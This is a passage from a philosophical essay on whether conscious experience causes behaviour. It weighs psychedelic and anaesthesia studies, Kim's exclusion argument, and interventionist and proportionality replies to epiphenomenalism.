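If experience depends on the 2A receptor, people should report stronger effects when a drug occupies more of them. Madsen, Fisher and colleagues (2019), in *Psychedelic effects of psilocybin correlate with serotonin 2A receptor occupancy*, tested this with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, which the body converts into its active form, psilocin. They injected a slightly radioactive tracer that attaches to 2A receptors and used a PET scanner to measure how much of it stuck in the cortex. Psilocin takes up receptors, which leaves fewer for the tracer, so the fall in tracer binding shows how many receptors the drug occupies:

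occupancy = 100% × (binding before the drug − binding after it) / binding before the drug

Eight volunteers took between 3 and 30 milligrams without knowing the dose. The researchers scanned them about an hour later, and five of them again about six hours after the dose. The volunteers rated the intensity of the experience from 0 to 10 every 20 minutes until the effects wore off. In the first scan, psilocin occupied between 43% and 72% of the receptors.

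Pharmacologists have a standard formula, the Hill-Langmuir equation, for predicting occupancy from the concentration of a drug. Drug molecules constantly attach to receptors and come off again. If the concentration is C and the occupied fraction of receptors is f, molecules attach at a rate proportional to C(1 − f), because they can only attach to free receptors, and come off at a rate proportional to f. When the two rates balance, f = C/(K + C), where K is the concentration that fills half the receptors. Madsen and colleagues allowed for a ceiling below 100%, which they called Occmax, and wrote EC50 for the concentration that gives half of this ceiling:

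occupancy = Occmax × C / (EC50 + C)

The best fit to their scans had Occmax = 76.6% and EC50 = 1.95 micrograms of psilocin per litre of blood plasma.

One volunteer took 12 milligrams and averaged 12.6 micrograms of psilocin per litre of plasma during the first scan. The formula gives an occupancy of 76.6 × 12.6 / (1.95 + 12.6) = 66.3%, and the scanner measured 66.4%. By the second scan, the level had fallen to 3.4 micrograms per litre. The formula gives 76.6 × 3.4 / (1.95 + 3.4) = 48.7%, while the scanner measured 42.9%. The near-perfect match in the first scan is partly luck, and the researchers had fitted the formula to these same scans. Between the scans, the psilocin level fell by almost three quarters but the predicted occupancy fell by only about a quarter, which shows why a trip doesn't fade in proportion to the drug in the blood.

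Across the 13 scans, occupancy accounted for 81% of the variation in how intense people said the experience was. The best-fitting curve, intensity = −0.02 × occupancy + 0.002 × occupancy², gets steeper as occupancy rises. It gives an intensity of about 3 out of 10 at 43% occupancy and about 7.5 at 66%, but the published coefficients are rounded so heavily that the second figure could be off by two points or more.

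People differ a lot in how they respond to a given dose. The volunteer who took 12 milligrams reached a higher peak level of psilocin than others who took 15, 18 and 24. Barrett, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Human Cortical Serotonin 2A Receptor Occupancy by Psilocybin*, gave four people the same dose relative to body weight and found an average occupancy of 39.5% across the regions they measured. In one region on the left side of the brain, occupancy ranged from 48% to 91% between people. These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the study used a different tracer. People also differ in 2A binding before they take a drug, and *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that those with lower binding tend to have a longer peak and a more mystical experience.

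Researchers know much less about what happens between the receptor and the experience. One popular idea is that psychedelics increase the entropy, or unpredictability, of brain activity. In *Multi-metric evaluations of acute psychedelic effects on fMRI brain entropy* (2026), McCulloch, Olsen and colleagues applied 14 published measures of entropy to 121 brain scans from 28 people, taken before and after psilocybin. Five measures rose fairly consistently with the drug's effects, one gave mixed results, and eight showed no consistent association. The measures also correlated only weakly with one another. Froese, who cites raised entropy under psychedelics in support of irruption theory, therefore needs to specify which kind of entropy he means.

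### Dreaming under anaesthesia

Anaesthetics are the usual example of drugs that switch experience off. Whether a patient responds is an unreliable test of whether experience has gone, though it is the main one doctors use. Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, gave 20 healthy volunteers the anaesthetic propofol until it took a loud call of their name and a hard pinch of the shoulder muscle to rouse them. The researchers woke each volunteer up to three times with the drug still running and immediately asked, "What did you experience?" Of 52 attempted awakenings, 24 produced a report of an experience, including one volunteer's report of being part of a wolf pack.

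Some of these dreams may have begun while people were waking up, and some people who reported nothing may have forgotten. Reports seem to depend heavily on when researchers ask. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies and found that often 40% to 80% of participants in experiments recalled dreams, compared with 3% to 8% in most large clinical trials. They attribute the gap to differences in method. In *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, researchers collected reports only after people had recovered, and nobody who had received propofol described any experience. Participants who had received ketamine described elaborate dreams, so the drug matters too.

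Surgical patients can also be conscious of their surroundings without anyone noticing. Anaesthetists often give a second drug that paralyses the muscles, but if they keep it out of one forearm, the patient can still move that hand. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a meta-analysis of 1,131 apparently anaesthetised patients, of whom 393 responded to a command at some point.

These results weaken Huxley's example of the sergeant. If people who barely respond to a hard pinch can be dreaming, then his failure to react to pins and shocks is poor evidence that he felt nothing.

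Propofol disrupts the brain's control of the muscles along with everything else, so when someone has a vivid dream under the drug but lies still, the stillness doesn't show what the dream would have done in a working brain. An epiphenomenalist therefore can't cite the stillness as evidence that the dream had no effects. The volunteers also described their dreams once someone woke them up.

### The argument from neural dependence

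In *Matter and Consciousness* (1984), the philosopher Paul Churchland used familiar facts about drugs to argue against the dualist view that reasoning, emotion and consciousness take place in a separate, non-physical mind. On this view, the mind uses the brain much as a pilot uses a cockpit, receiving information from the senses and sending out decisions. Damage to the cockpit can give the pilot false readings or stop the controls from working, but it should not make the pilot miserable or unable to think clearly.

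Churchland mentions that alcohol, narcotics and the degeneration of nerve tissue in old age can all impair reasoning, and that psychiatrists use many chemicals to control emotions. Anaesthetics, caffeine and a blow to the head affect consciousness. We would expect these effects if thinking and feeling are activities of the brain, but they would be surprising if the brain only passed messages to and from a mind that did the thinking and feeling. Churchland calls this the argument from the neural dependence of all known mental phenomena.

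The experiments with psychedelics make his point more precise. A pilot with faulty instruments might report strange colours, but the Basel volunteers also reported that time had changed and that their sense of self was dissolving. Both effects faded when ketanserin took hold. Someone's sense of being a self at all depends, then, on what is attached to one kind of receptor. This makes it harder to defend the idea of a separate mind by saying that LSD only gives it bizarre information, from which it draws bizarre conclusions.

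Churchland concedes that his argument does not threaten property dualism. Property dualists place mental activity in the brain, so they expect a drug that changes the brain to change its experiential properties too. Most epiphenomenalists today are property dualists, so the concession applies to them.

His concession follows from how evidence works. When someone compares two theories A and B in the light of evidence E, the rule is

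odds after E = odds before E × (probability of E if A is true / probability of E if B is true)

Evidence shifts the odds only if one theory made it more likely than the other did. Take E to be the finding that the LSD experience faded as ketanserin blocked the receptors:

| View | Why the experience fades |
|---|---|
| Identity theory | The experience is a brain process, and ketanserin changed that process |
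| Property dualism, with or without epiphenomenalism | Laws of nature link brain processes to experiential properties, so both change together |
| Interactionism | The brain affects experience, which is half of what the view asserts |
| Russellian monism | Ketanserin changed the organisation of matter that is, in itself, experience or its ingredients |
| Illusionism | Ketanserin changed the brain processes that make people think they have such experiences |

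All five make the finding about equally likely, so it barely shifts the odds between them. Descartes would have had more trouble explaining it, because he thought that pure intellect could operate without the brain. A modern interactionist can instead say that the brain produces a non-physical mind, which stops when the brain stops but affects the brain until then.

Physicalists can fairly reply that dualism in general, unlike physicalism, allows experience to vary while the brain stays the same. Dualists have to add laws that tie the two together, whereas identity theory already implies the connection. So the evidence favours physicalism over dualism in general, although not over a dualism that already contains the right laws. Physicalists can then object that those laws are an extra assumption, which makes that dualism less likely before anyone looks at the evidence. This argument from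 simplicity is reasonable, but more drug trials won't settle it.

### The brain as a filter

Some dualists doubt that the brain produces experience. William James, who had opposed epiphenomenalism in 1890, made the classic case in a lecture he published in 1898 as *Human Immortality*. He accepted the physiologists' formula that thought is a function of the brain, but distinguished three kinds of function. A kettle produces steam, a crossbow's trigger releases a string that is already under tension, and a coloured glass lets light through and alters it. James suggested that the brain might be like the glass.

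Scratching a stained-glass window changes the pattern of light on the floor, and painting the window black removes the light, even though the window doesn't make the light. Similarly, James said, physiologists observe only that thoughts vary with states of the brain, which fits the idea that the brain transmits consciousness as well as the idea that it produces it. He thought transmission was no more mysterious than production, because nobody understood how the brain could produce consciousness.

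Later writers gave the idea a more specific form. Henri Bergson and C. D. Broad suggested that the brain mainly keeps things out of awareness, so that people attend only to what is useful. Aldous Huxley, the half-brother of Andrew Huxley and another grandson of the biologist, popularised this in *The Doors of Perception* (1954) after taking 0.4 grams of mescaline. He called the brain a "reducing valve" and proposed that mescaline opened it by reducing the brain's supply of sugar.

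The idea became popular again in 2012, when Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues published *Neural correlates of the psychedelic state*. They injected volunteers with psilocybin in a brain scanner and found that blood flow fell in several important regions and rose in none. Volunteers whose blood flow fell more reported more intense effects. The researchers themselves mentioned Huxley's valve. Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher who thinks that the physical world is itself mental, argues that such results are hard to reconcile with physicalism. If experience is brain activity, he says, a richer experience should need more brain activity.

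Neuroscientists have several answers. The most basic is that these brain scanners measure blood, and blood flow is only an indirect guide to what nerve cells are doing. McCulloch and colleagues note that other research has found increased blood flow under psilocybin and decreased flow under LSD, although the two drugs feel much alike. They add that a related drug changes the link between nerve activity and blood flow in mice. In 1997, Franz Vollenweider and colleagues measured how much sugar the brain uses and found that psilocybin raised it, particularly in the frontal lobes, which is the opposite of what Aldous Huxley expected.

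Electrical recordings are more direct. *Psilocybin for Treating Psychiatric Disorders* describes an experiment in which 15 men received psilocybin while researchers recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. Brain rhythms became weaker over a wide range of frequencies. This supports Kastrup less than it first seems to, because the strength of a rhythm depends on how many cells are active at the same moment, as well as on how active they are. An audience that stops clapping in time makes a weaker beat even if everyone claps just as hard. The researchers' model of the data linked the weaker rhythms to cells that had become easier to excite.

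Most physicalist theories hold that experience depends on how brain activity is organised, and physicalism has never required that more activity produce more experience. In a generalised seizure, huge numbers of cells fire together and the person loses consciousness. The simple version of the filter theory, which predicts more experience from less activity, has trouble with propofol. Propofol lowers brain activity much more widely than psilocybin does, yet people under it report a dream at best. A filter theorist has to say which activity does the filtering and which lets experience through. Until someone does, the theory is compatible with a drug that expands experience, one that shrinks it and one that leaves it unchanged, so none of them gives it much support.

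James's general point survives these answers. Drug experiments show that experience changes with the brain, but no such experiment can exclude the possibility that the brain shapes consciousness without creating it. This is only a reason not to rule out transmission, which is much weaker than a reason to believe it. James knew this, and appealed to apparitions and clairvoyant visions as evidence that would favour transmission, but most scientists do not think such things happen.

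The filter theory also has a problem with physics. After an LSD trip, people talk about what they experienced. If that experience came from outside the brain, it had to affect the brain for them to talk about it, so the filter theory needs a new law of nature, just as interactionism does. A filter theorist could avoid this by saying that nothing passes from the wider mind to the brain, but then the supposed transmission would not explain anything people say about their trips.

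### Which way the influence runs

The first part of step 3, that experience depends on the brain, is therefore well supported, at least in the sense that changing the brain changes experience. Drugs don't directly support the second part, that experience adds nothing to the explanation of behaviour, because in every experiment described here researchers changed the brain and recorded the effect on experience, and never changed experience first to see the effect on the brain.

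The brain's influence on experience does not rule out an influence of experience on the brain. Similarly, the shape of a valley determines where its river flows, and the river also erodes the valley. Someone who repeatedly dammed the valley and watched the river change course would learn nothing about erosion. Interactionists can therefore accept every result from Basel and Copenhagen.

Even a better drug study couldn't test the reverse direction, from experience to the brain, because any drug that changes an experience does so by changing the brain. When the Basel volunteers lowered their ratings after taking ketanserin, both their 2A receptors and their experiences had changed. Giving a rating is also behaviour, since it requires moving a hand. The volunteers would say that they gave lower numbers because the trip was fading. An epiphenomenalist would say that the change in their brains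 caused both the fading and the lower numbers. The trial's results fit both explanations, because the experience and the brain changed together in all 48 sessions.

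## Whether the two premises make experience causally idle

Causal closure and brain dependence make experience idle only if experience is also distinct from its neural basis and actions don't regularly have two sufficient causes. The argument leaves these two further premises unstated.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim based his exclusion argument on these premises. The name comes from the idea that a sufficient physical cause excludes any other. Kim used the argument to press other philosophers to identify mental properties with physical ones. He did not mean it as a defence of epiphenomenalism, since he assumed that mental states do affect what people do.

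### Five claims that cannot all be true

Baysan, in *Rejecting Epiphobia*, illustrates the argument with Hilda, who touches a hot stove. Her hand jerking away is a poor example of pain causing behaviour, because people pull back from a hot stove before they feel anything, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. But a moment later her hand hurts, and she decides to run cold water over it. Applied to the cold water, the five claims are:

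1. Mental causation: Hilda's pain is a sufficient cause of her turning on the tap.
2. Causal closure: every event that has a cause at a given time has a sufficient physical cause at that time.
3. Exclusion: if an event has two or more sufficient causes at the same time, it is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs.
4. No systematic overdetermination: this may happen occasionally, as it probably did to Caesar, but it does not happen every time someone acts on a feeling.
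5. Distinctness: the pain is not identical to anything physical.

Suppose the pain did cause her to turn on the tap. Closure implies that something physical at that moment, presumably an event in her brain, was also enough to cause her action. Distinctness implies that the pain was not that brain event, so there were two sufficient causes. By exclusion, her action was overdetermined, but according to the fourth claim, this does not happen regularly. Any four of the claims therefore imply that the remaining one is false, and epiphenomenalists reject mental causation.

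The argument from physics does not need the premise that experience depends on the brain, so it would be just as strong if nobody had ever run a drug trial. It would also rule out physical effects from a soul that did not depend on the brain. Brain dependence lets epiphenomenalists explain why pain so reliably occurs before people act to relieve it, which they would otherwise have to treat as a huge coincidence.

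Baysan thinks philosophers accept the argument too easily. Property dualists are not physicalists, so they may reject closure, although they then need experience to change what particles do. Physicalists may reject exclusion, because two sufficient causes need not compete. Suppose a lift won't move because the ten people in it weigh 700 kilograms in total. Their ten individual weights are also enough to keep it from moving. The total differs from that list of weights, since other lists would also add up to 700, but nobody would conclude that the two causes compete. The question is whether pain and the brain are related as closely as a total and the numbers that make it up.

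### Accepting two causes

Someone could also keep exclusion and accept that Hilda's action is overdetermined. In a 1991 passage quoted in *Kim on Causal Exclusion*, Kim wrote that this "seems absurd". *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination* (2013) lists three reasons he gave: overdetermination is implausible, it makes mental properties dispensable, and it violates causal closure. The paper argues that all three fail.

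The objection that this is implausible has some force if the two causes are independent, because it would be strange if every murder happened to involve two assassins striking at the same instant. But a property dualist believes that laws of nature link each experience to its neural basis, so it is no coincidence that they occur together.

The worry about closure is that if the pain were enough by itself, it would move Hilda's hand even without the brain event, and the movement would then have no physical cause. A defender can answer that, under the same laws, a pain never occurs without its neural basis, so this situation never arises.

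The objection that overdetermination makes the pain dispensable is harder to answer. If the brain event had occurred without the pain, Hilda would have turned on the tap anyway, but the point of believing in mental causation was that the pain makes a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody could ever have grounds for believing in the extra cause, since a physical cause would already account for everything the extra one supposedly did. People who accept overdetermination can still call pain a cause, but they give up most of what they wanted that claim to mean.

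### If the pain is the brain event

Identity theorists reject distinctness. If the man upstairs is the plumber and the plumber mended the sink, the man upstairs mended the sink, and it makes no sense to ask what he added to the plumber's work. Likewise, if Hilda's pain is the brain event that led her to turn on the tap, the pain has every effect that the brain event has. There is only one cause, and it is physical, as closure requires.

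This answers the exclusion argument completely if the identity holds. Many people find the identity very hard to believe, because nothing about the firing of nerve cells seems to explain why it should hurt. Drug trials do little to settle whether the identity holds, since property dualists predict the same results.

It also matters what is identical to what. In 1970, Donald Davidson proposed that each individual mental event is identical to some physical event, but that no strict laws govern mental events as such. Critics replied that mental events would then cause things only because of their physical properties, just as the soprano's singing shatters the window because of its pitch and loudness. Terence Horgan coined "quausation" for what seems to be missing, a mental event causing something because it is mental (*qua* mental).

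If the painfulness of Hilda's pain is like the meaning of the soprano's word, her pain causes her to turn on the tap, but its painfulness does not. Baysan argues that she is still the agent of her action because one of her mental states caused it. But he concedes that she would be wrong to say she is running the water because of how painful the burn is. This is a large concession, because people who say that pain makes them do things mean that the hurting does.

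An identity theorist can avoid it by identifying properties as well as events, so that being in pain is having a certain kind of brain activity. But dogs presumably feel pain too, and their brains differ from ours. Beebee adds the possibilities that Martians feel pain and that one person's pain involves different neural properties at different times. Philosophers call this multiple realisation. If being in pain were identical to neural property P₁ in people and to P₂ in dogs, then P₁ and P₂ would be identical, and they are not. Many physicalists, called non-reductive physicalists, have concluded that being in pain is a property distinct from both, although there is nothing to it beyond the physical.

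The exclusion problem then returns. Hilda has P₁, which in the circumstances is enough to make her say "ouch". Being in pain is a different property from P₁, so it seems to play no part in causing this. A physicalist who believes in multiple realisation therefore faces much the same problem as a dualist.

Kim's own solution was to define a mental property by its causal role and then identify each instance of it with whatever plays that role in the creature that has it. If pain is whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance, then it is P₁ in Hilda and P₂ in her dog. But Kim, who did the most to turn epiphenomenalism into a threat for other philosophers, ended up accepting it for the felt qualities of experience. He did not think that anyone could define these qualities by their causal role, and Baumgartner reports in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism* that Kim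 concluded they are not causes.

### Shoemaker's subset reply

Sydney Shoemaker (2007) proposed a way for non-reductive physicalists to keep mental causes. Suppose a vending machine accepts any coin of a certain width and weight. A steel coin and a brass coin both work, but the steel one also sticks to a magnet. Having the right width and weight therefore gives a coin some, but not all, of the steel coin's powers. If someone uses the steel coin, the machine releases a drink because the coin has the right width and weight, not because it is steel, since a brass coin would have worked just as well.

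On Shoemaker's view, mental properties are like this. P₁ makes Hilda wince and seek relief, and P₂ does the same to her dog, but they produce different magnetic fields around the head. The powers of being in pain are those that P₁ and P₂ share. They are a subset of P₁'s powers, so pain does not compete with P₁ as a cause any more than the coin's weight competes with the coin. P₂ or any other realiser of pain would also have led to some attempt at relief, so pain is a better candidate than P₁ for the cause of Hilda's attempt.

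Kim objected in 2010 that this assumes what it needs to show, namely that the mental property has causal powers at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the debate is still lively.

The objection has much less force against beliefs than against experiences. A belief plausibly leads, by its nature, to certain inferences and actions, so it includes the power to produce them. But if a pain is defined by how it feels, a defender of the subset reply still has to show that feeling that way includes the power to make people seek relief, which an epiphenomenalist denies. The subset reply works for experience only if experience consists of causal powers.

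### The fork and the chain

Suppose that experience is distinct from its neural basis after all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two diagrams of how it might be connected to behaviour. In the epiphenomenalist's diagram, which has the shape of a fork, a brain event causes the experience and separately causes the next brain event, which leads to the movement:

experience ← brain event → later brain event → movement

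The interactionist's diagram is a chain. The brain event causes the experience, and the later brain event happens only because of the experience:

brain event → experience → later brain event → movement

In both diagrams the pain always comes before the movement, so we can't use that regularity to decide between them. Similarly, a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and brings on a storm. The barometer regularly falls first, and it may even be true that if it had not fallen, there would have been no storm, but its fall doesn't cause the storm. People should therefore expect a lifetime of hurting and then reaching for the tablets on the fork as well as on the chain. The barometer example isn't evidence for the fork, though, because events that regularly follow one another can also be cause and effect, as when each falling domino knocks over the next.

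The psychologist Wilhelm Wundt noted in 1912 that even a simple sensation goes with a very complicated combination of nerve processes. Some epiphenomenalists take this to favour the fork, because the complicated nerve activity needed to move a hand seems more likely to come from the complicated processes already under way than from a simple sensation. This is weak evidence, because a simple cause can have complicated effects, as when a starting pistol sets off a race, and because some experiences, such as looking at a crowded street, are not simple.

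Causal closure is a better reason to prefer the fork, but only in a strict form. If closure means only that every caused physical event has a sufficient physical cause, the chain satisfies it, because the first brain event is physical and is enough to cause the later one through the experience. Baysan's version adds "at that time", so something physical must already be enough for the movement while the pain is occurring. Carroll's argument, if it succeeds, supports this stricter version, since the equation of the Core Theory takes the physical state at one moment to the state at the next without anything else in between.

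### A drug as an intervention

People know that barometers don't cause storms partly because holding a barometer's needle up doesn't stop a storm from arriving. A drug trial looks like the same sort of test for experience, since the researchers in Basel deliberately cut LSD trips short and observed what happened to people's ratings.

Let b be the state of the brain that ketanserin changes, e the experience and r the rating. The experience depends on the brain in both diagrams, so e = g(b) for some function g. In the chain, the rating depends on the experience, so r = h(e) = h(g(b)). In the fork, the rating depends directly on the brain, so r = f(b). For any chain, the fork with f(b) = h(g(b)) for every brain state b predicts the same rating in every session.

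The reverse is not quite true. The chain requires two brain states that give the same experience to give the same rating too, whereas the fork does not. Finding two such states with different ratings would be evidence against the chain. But a researcher would need to know that the experiences were the same, and the main way to find out is to ask people for reports, which are also behaviour. An interactionist could also explain the different ratings by saying that the brain influences them directly as well as through the experience.

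*Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) calls an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes more than one thing at once, like a thick finger that presses two piano keys. Ketanserin is fat-handed, as is every other drug that alters experience.

### Cutting the tails off mice

Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2007) think the exclusion argument goes wrong because it relies on a test that makes no sense. Mice with long tails tend to have offspring with long tails, but the parents' tails don't cause the offspring's. Experimenters can check this by cutting off the parents' tails. The genes stay the same, and the offspring's tails are just as long as before. The parents' tails and the offspring's tails form a fork, since both are effects of the same genes.

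If an experience is realised in the brain, nobody can remove it while holding its neural basis fixed, just as nobody can change the total weight in a lift while every passenger's weight stays the same. Shapiro and Sober conclude that it is a mistake to ask what the experience contributes *in addition* to its neural basis. An experience can be a cause even if it can't be removed separately in this way, and scientists have to find out by experiment which causes there are.

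Shapiro and Sober's reply depends on experience being realised in the brain, and a property dualist denies that it is. She thinks that the brain causes experience according to a law of nature, much as genes cause tails. For her, it makes sense to test whether Hilda would still turn on the tap if the pain were removed and its neural basis kept. Nobody can carry out this test, because the law always brings the pain back. Their reply therefore protects physicalists from the exclusion argument, but gives a dualist no reason to think that experience does anything.

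Even a physicalist who shows that an argument against mental causes fails has not thereby shown that there are such causes. Kim wrote that a mental property would have to "ride piggyback on physical causal chains", and asked what entitles it to the free ride. Baltimore (2010) takes Kim's side in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*. He argues that there are other grounds for denying that mental events have effects, besides the kind that the mice illustrate.

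### Woodward's interventions

Shapiro and Sober rely on a theory of causation from the philosopher James Woodward. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything that is not on a path from X to Y stays fixed. An intervention I on X has to meet four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I takes over control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
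3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that works by a route not passing through X.

The finger on the barometer meets all of these conditions, and the storm doesn't change, so the barometer doesn't cause the storm. The Basel trial also does well if X is the drug. The session with ketanserin was chosen at random, so the choice didn't depend on the volunteers' moods or expectations, and the researchers could conclude that ketanserin lowered the ratings. But if X is the experience, the trial fails the third condition, because ketanserin also changes the experience's neural basis, which on the fork and on most physicalist views affects the rating by itself.

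Baumgartner turns this into a general argument. Let M be a mental property and P its neural basis, and suppose M is distinct from P but never changes unless P does. Let B be a behaviour that P causes. To show that M causes B, someone would need an intervention that changes M and is independent of P, because P causes B without working through M. But every change in M comes with a change in P, so no such intervention is possible. On Woodward's definition, M therefore does not cause B.

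So the theory that Shapiro and Sober used against epiphenomenalism implies epiphenomenalism, at least for mental properties distinct from physical ones. Baumgartner does not accept this conclusion. He thinks either the definition is too strict or mental properties are reducible to physical ones.

Woodward revised the definition. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that exclusion arguments depend on holding the wrong things fixed. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) adds that an intervention on a higher-level property also changes its realiser, and that this does not invalidate the experiment. This seems right for the lift. An engineer can test whether total weight affects the lift by asking a few passengers to get out, even though this also changes the list of individual weights.

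Baumgartner had already considered a revision along these lines and objected to it. Suppose researchers change M, let P change with it, and find that B changes. Either P alone caused the change in B, or M and P both did. Every such experiment is compatible with both explanations, so none is evidence that M is a cause. The revised definition counts M as a cause anyway, which Baumgartner says begs the question against the epiphenomenalist. It also abandons Woodward's principle that different causal structures must differ in what interventions would do.

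Another revision would apply the theory only where an independent intervention is possible. Woodward suggested something like this in 2008, when he wrote that causal claims lack a clear sense if no coherent intervention corresponds to them. The exclusion argument then fails, but if pain is distinct from its neural basis, it would be neither true nor false that pain makes people do things. This is not much use to non-reductive physicalists, who want to say that it is true.

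More than one kind of causation may be at stake. Some philosophers distinguish making a difference to an event from producing it, and think that exclusion arguments work only for production, which Helen Beebee calls "oomphy" causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that an epiphenomenalist could agree. If the brain alone produces our behavior, she may consider her view vindicated, even if pain causes behavior in some other sense.

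### Whether closure belongs to physics

In *Causal Stance* (2026), the University of Tokyo engineers Ohmura and Kuniyoshi reject the exclusion argument at an earlier step. They argue that causal closure can't be stated in the language of physics. Newton's law f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration, but the equals sign doesn't show which quantities determine which. People can change an object's acceleration by pushing it, but they generally can't change the force by adjusting the acceleration. To record this difference, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi borrow an assignment symbol from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and write a := f/m, which means that force and mass determine acceleration and not the other way round. Physicists don't need this symbol, but without it the equations contain no causes, so there is no fact about whether every physical event has a physical cause.

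Physicists do need determinism, according to Ohmura and Kuniyoshi, meaning that physical states alone determine other physical states. They accuse Kim of equating determinism with closure. They propose to describe a brain in two ways. In the "Physical Stance" there are only states and laws, and determinism holds. In the "Causal Stance" there are also arrows from causes to effects, and a mental state may be among the causes of a physical one. Closure is false in the Causal Stance, even though no particle does anything that physics does not predict.

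They are right that determining is not the same as causing. If the laws work equally well backwards, the complete state of the world tomorrow fixes today's state, but nobody thinks tomorrow's state causes today's. But an epiphenomenalist can restate the worry without the word "cause". If the physical state of Hilda and her surroundings fixes what her hand will do, then her hand would do the same thing if her experience were different and everything physical were the same. Anyone who thinks experience is distinct from the physical still has to explain how it could make a difference to what she does.

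Ohmura and Kuniyoshi describe the Dual-Laws Model to show that the Causal Stance can include mental causes. The model treats networks of nerve cells as mathematical functions. A higher level of the system selects some of these functions and combines them into an equation, for instance that applying two of them in either order should give the same result. The system measures how far the equation is from being true, and feedback adjusts the cells and synapses until the error disappears. The higher level changes its selection by its own rules. They count a change in the selection as a mental cause and the adjustment of the cells as its physical effect.

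In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) reach their conclusion without relaxing Woodward's conditions. They accept that nobody can intervene on a mental state by itself if it never changes without its neural basis. They give the example of an EEG, which records the combined activity of many nerve cells and can't change unless the cells do. In their model, however, the selection can change independently because it does not depend on the cells it regulates.

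It does depend on other cells. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi assign the selecting to a separate set of neural circuits, and they say in *Causal Stance* that they are not introducing anything non-physical. Their model describes one part of the brain controlling another, which Kim had no reason to deny and an epiphenomenalist also accepts. It may be a good account of attention or of changing one's mind, but they restrict their claims to the functional aspects of consciousness and remain agnostic about felt qualities considered in isolation. In Block's terms, they have given access-consciousness a causal role. The circuits in their model would regulate one another in the same way whether or not Hilda's burn hurt.

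## Whether experience can explain behaviour that physics already covers

Epiphenomenalists claim that pain never moves anyone's hand. In step 3 of their argument, they also claim that experience adds nothing to the explanation of behaviour. Most philosophers think the second claim follows from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the common view that if beliefs and desires had no effect on the body, nothing in a person's mind could explain what she does.

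A minority, the noncausalists, disagree. They think that giving someone's reasons explains the purpose of her action rather than its cause. The woman with the headache took a tablet to stop the ache. On this view, the ache belongs in the explanation because it is what she wanted to stop, whether or not it made her arm move.

Donald Davidson raised the standard difficulty for this view in 1963. Someone may have a reason to do something but do it for a different reason. The woman might have a headache and take an aspirin only because her doctor prescribed one a day for her heart. Both reasons make sense of the action, and the natural way to identify the one she acted on is to say which one caused her to take the aspirin.

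### What an explanation can offer

People who ask why something happened often want to know what made the difference. In *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, Mathieson recommends a two-part test for whether C makes the difference to E: E would happen if C did, and E would not happen if C did not. Since little in human life is that certain, he adds that it may be better to say that C makes E more likely.

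An explanation may also help people predict, and as the barometer shows, a factor can do this even if it fails Mathieson's test.

Explanations also differ in how much detail they give, and more detail is not always better. The philosopher Stephen Yablo illustrated this with a pigeon, called Sophie in McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, that has learned to peck only at red things. Sophie sees a scarlet paint chip and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson chip too, so "because it was scarlet" wrongly suggests that the shade mattered. "Because it was coloured" is too vague, since she ignores blue chips. "Because it was red" has the right amount of detail, because she would have pecked at a chip of any shade of red but not at one of any other colour.

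Laura Franklin-Hall objected that this depends on which alternatives one considers. If the chip could only have been scarlet or cyan, then "scarlet" matches Sophie's pecking just as well as "red" does. McDonald accepts this for a pigeon living beside a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint. Elsewhere the chip could have been crimson or olive green, which a list of two colours leaves out. The right level of detail therefore depends partly on what else might have happened.

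In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo applies the idea to pain. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Redness screens off scarlet because Sophie would still have pecked at a red chip that was not scarlet. Yablo argues that a headache can likewise screen off its neural basis from a wince, which supports Shoemaker's choice of pain over a particular brain state as the cause.

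This requires pain to be related to its neural basis much as red is to scarlet, which is open to doubt. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) objects that shades of one colour exclude each other, since nothing is scarlet and crimson all over, but a brain might be in two states at once that were each enough for pain. A property dualist has a simpler objection. She thinks a brain process hurts only because a law of nature makes it hurt, whereas a scarlet chip needs no such law to be red.

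### Rewriting the headache

A neuroscientist could take the sentence "She took the tablet because her head ached" and replace the ache with a complete description of its neural basis that afternoon, state N. The new sentence may be true, but it explains less well why she took the tablet. If she had not been in exactly state N, she would probably have been in a slightly different state, had much the same headache and taken the tablet anyway. Knowing that she was in N also helps little in predicting what she will do next week, because N will probably never recur.

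The neuroscientist could try listing every state that would have led her to the tablets. Yablo quotes W. V. Quine on the similar case of a cat that wants to get onto a roof. Quine thought the bodily states that would count as wanting this were too varied for any manageable anatomical description, even by someone who knew all about cats. We can easily group them with the word "wanting", just as we can group the woman's brain states with the word "ache". A neurologist would still need the neural detail to find out why one headache responds to a drug and another does not.

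*Respecting Privacy* (Clark, 2010) repeats a story from a magazine profile of the philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland. Patricia came home from a bad faculty meeting, said that her serotonin levels had hit bottom and her brain was awash in glucocorticoids, and asked for a glass of Chardonnay. Paul presumably understood her because he knew what mood goes with that chemistry, while someone who didn't know might have thought she needed emergency medical help.

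A functional description could replace the ache in this explanation: "She took the tablet because she was in a state that strain causes and that leads to complaint." This has about the right level of detail, since it covers headaches with many different neural bases. The state it describes also makes a difference in the right way, because she would not have taken the tablet without any such state.

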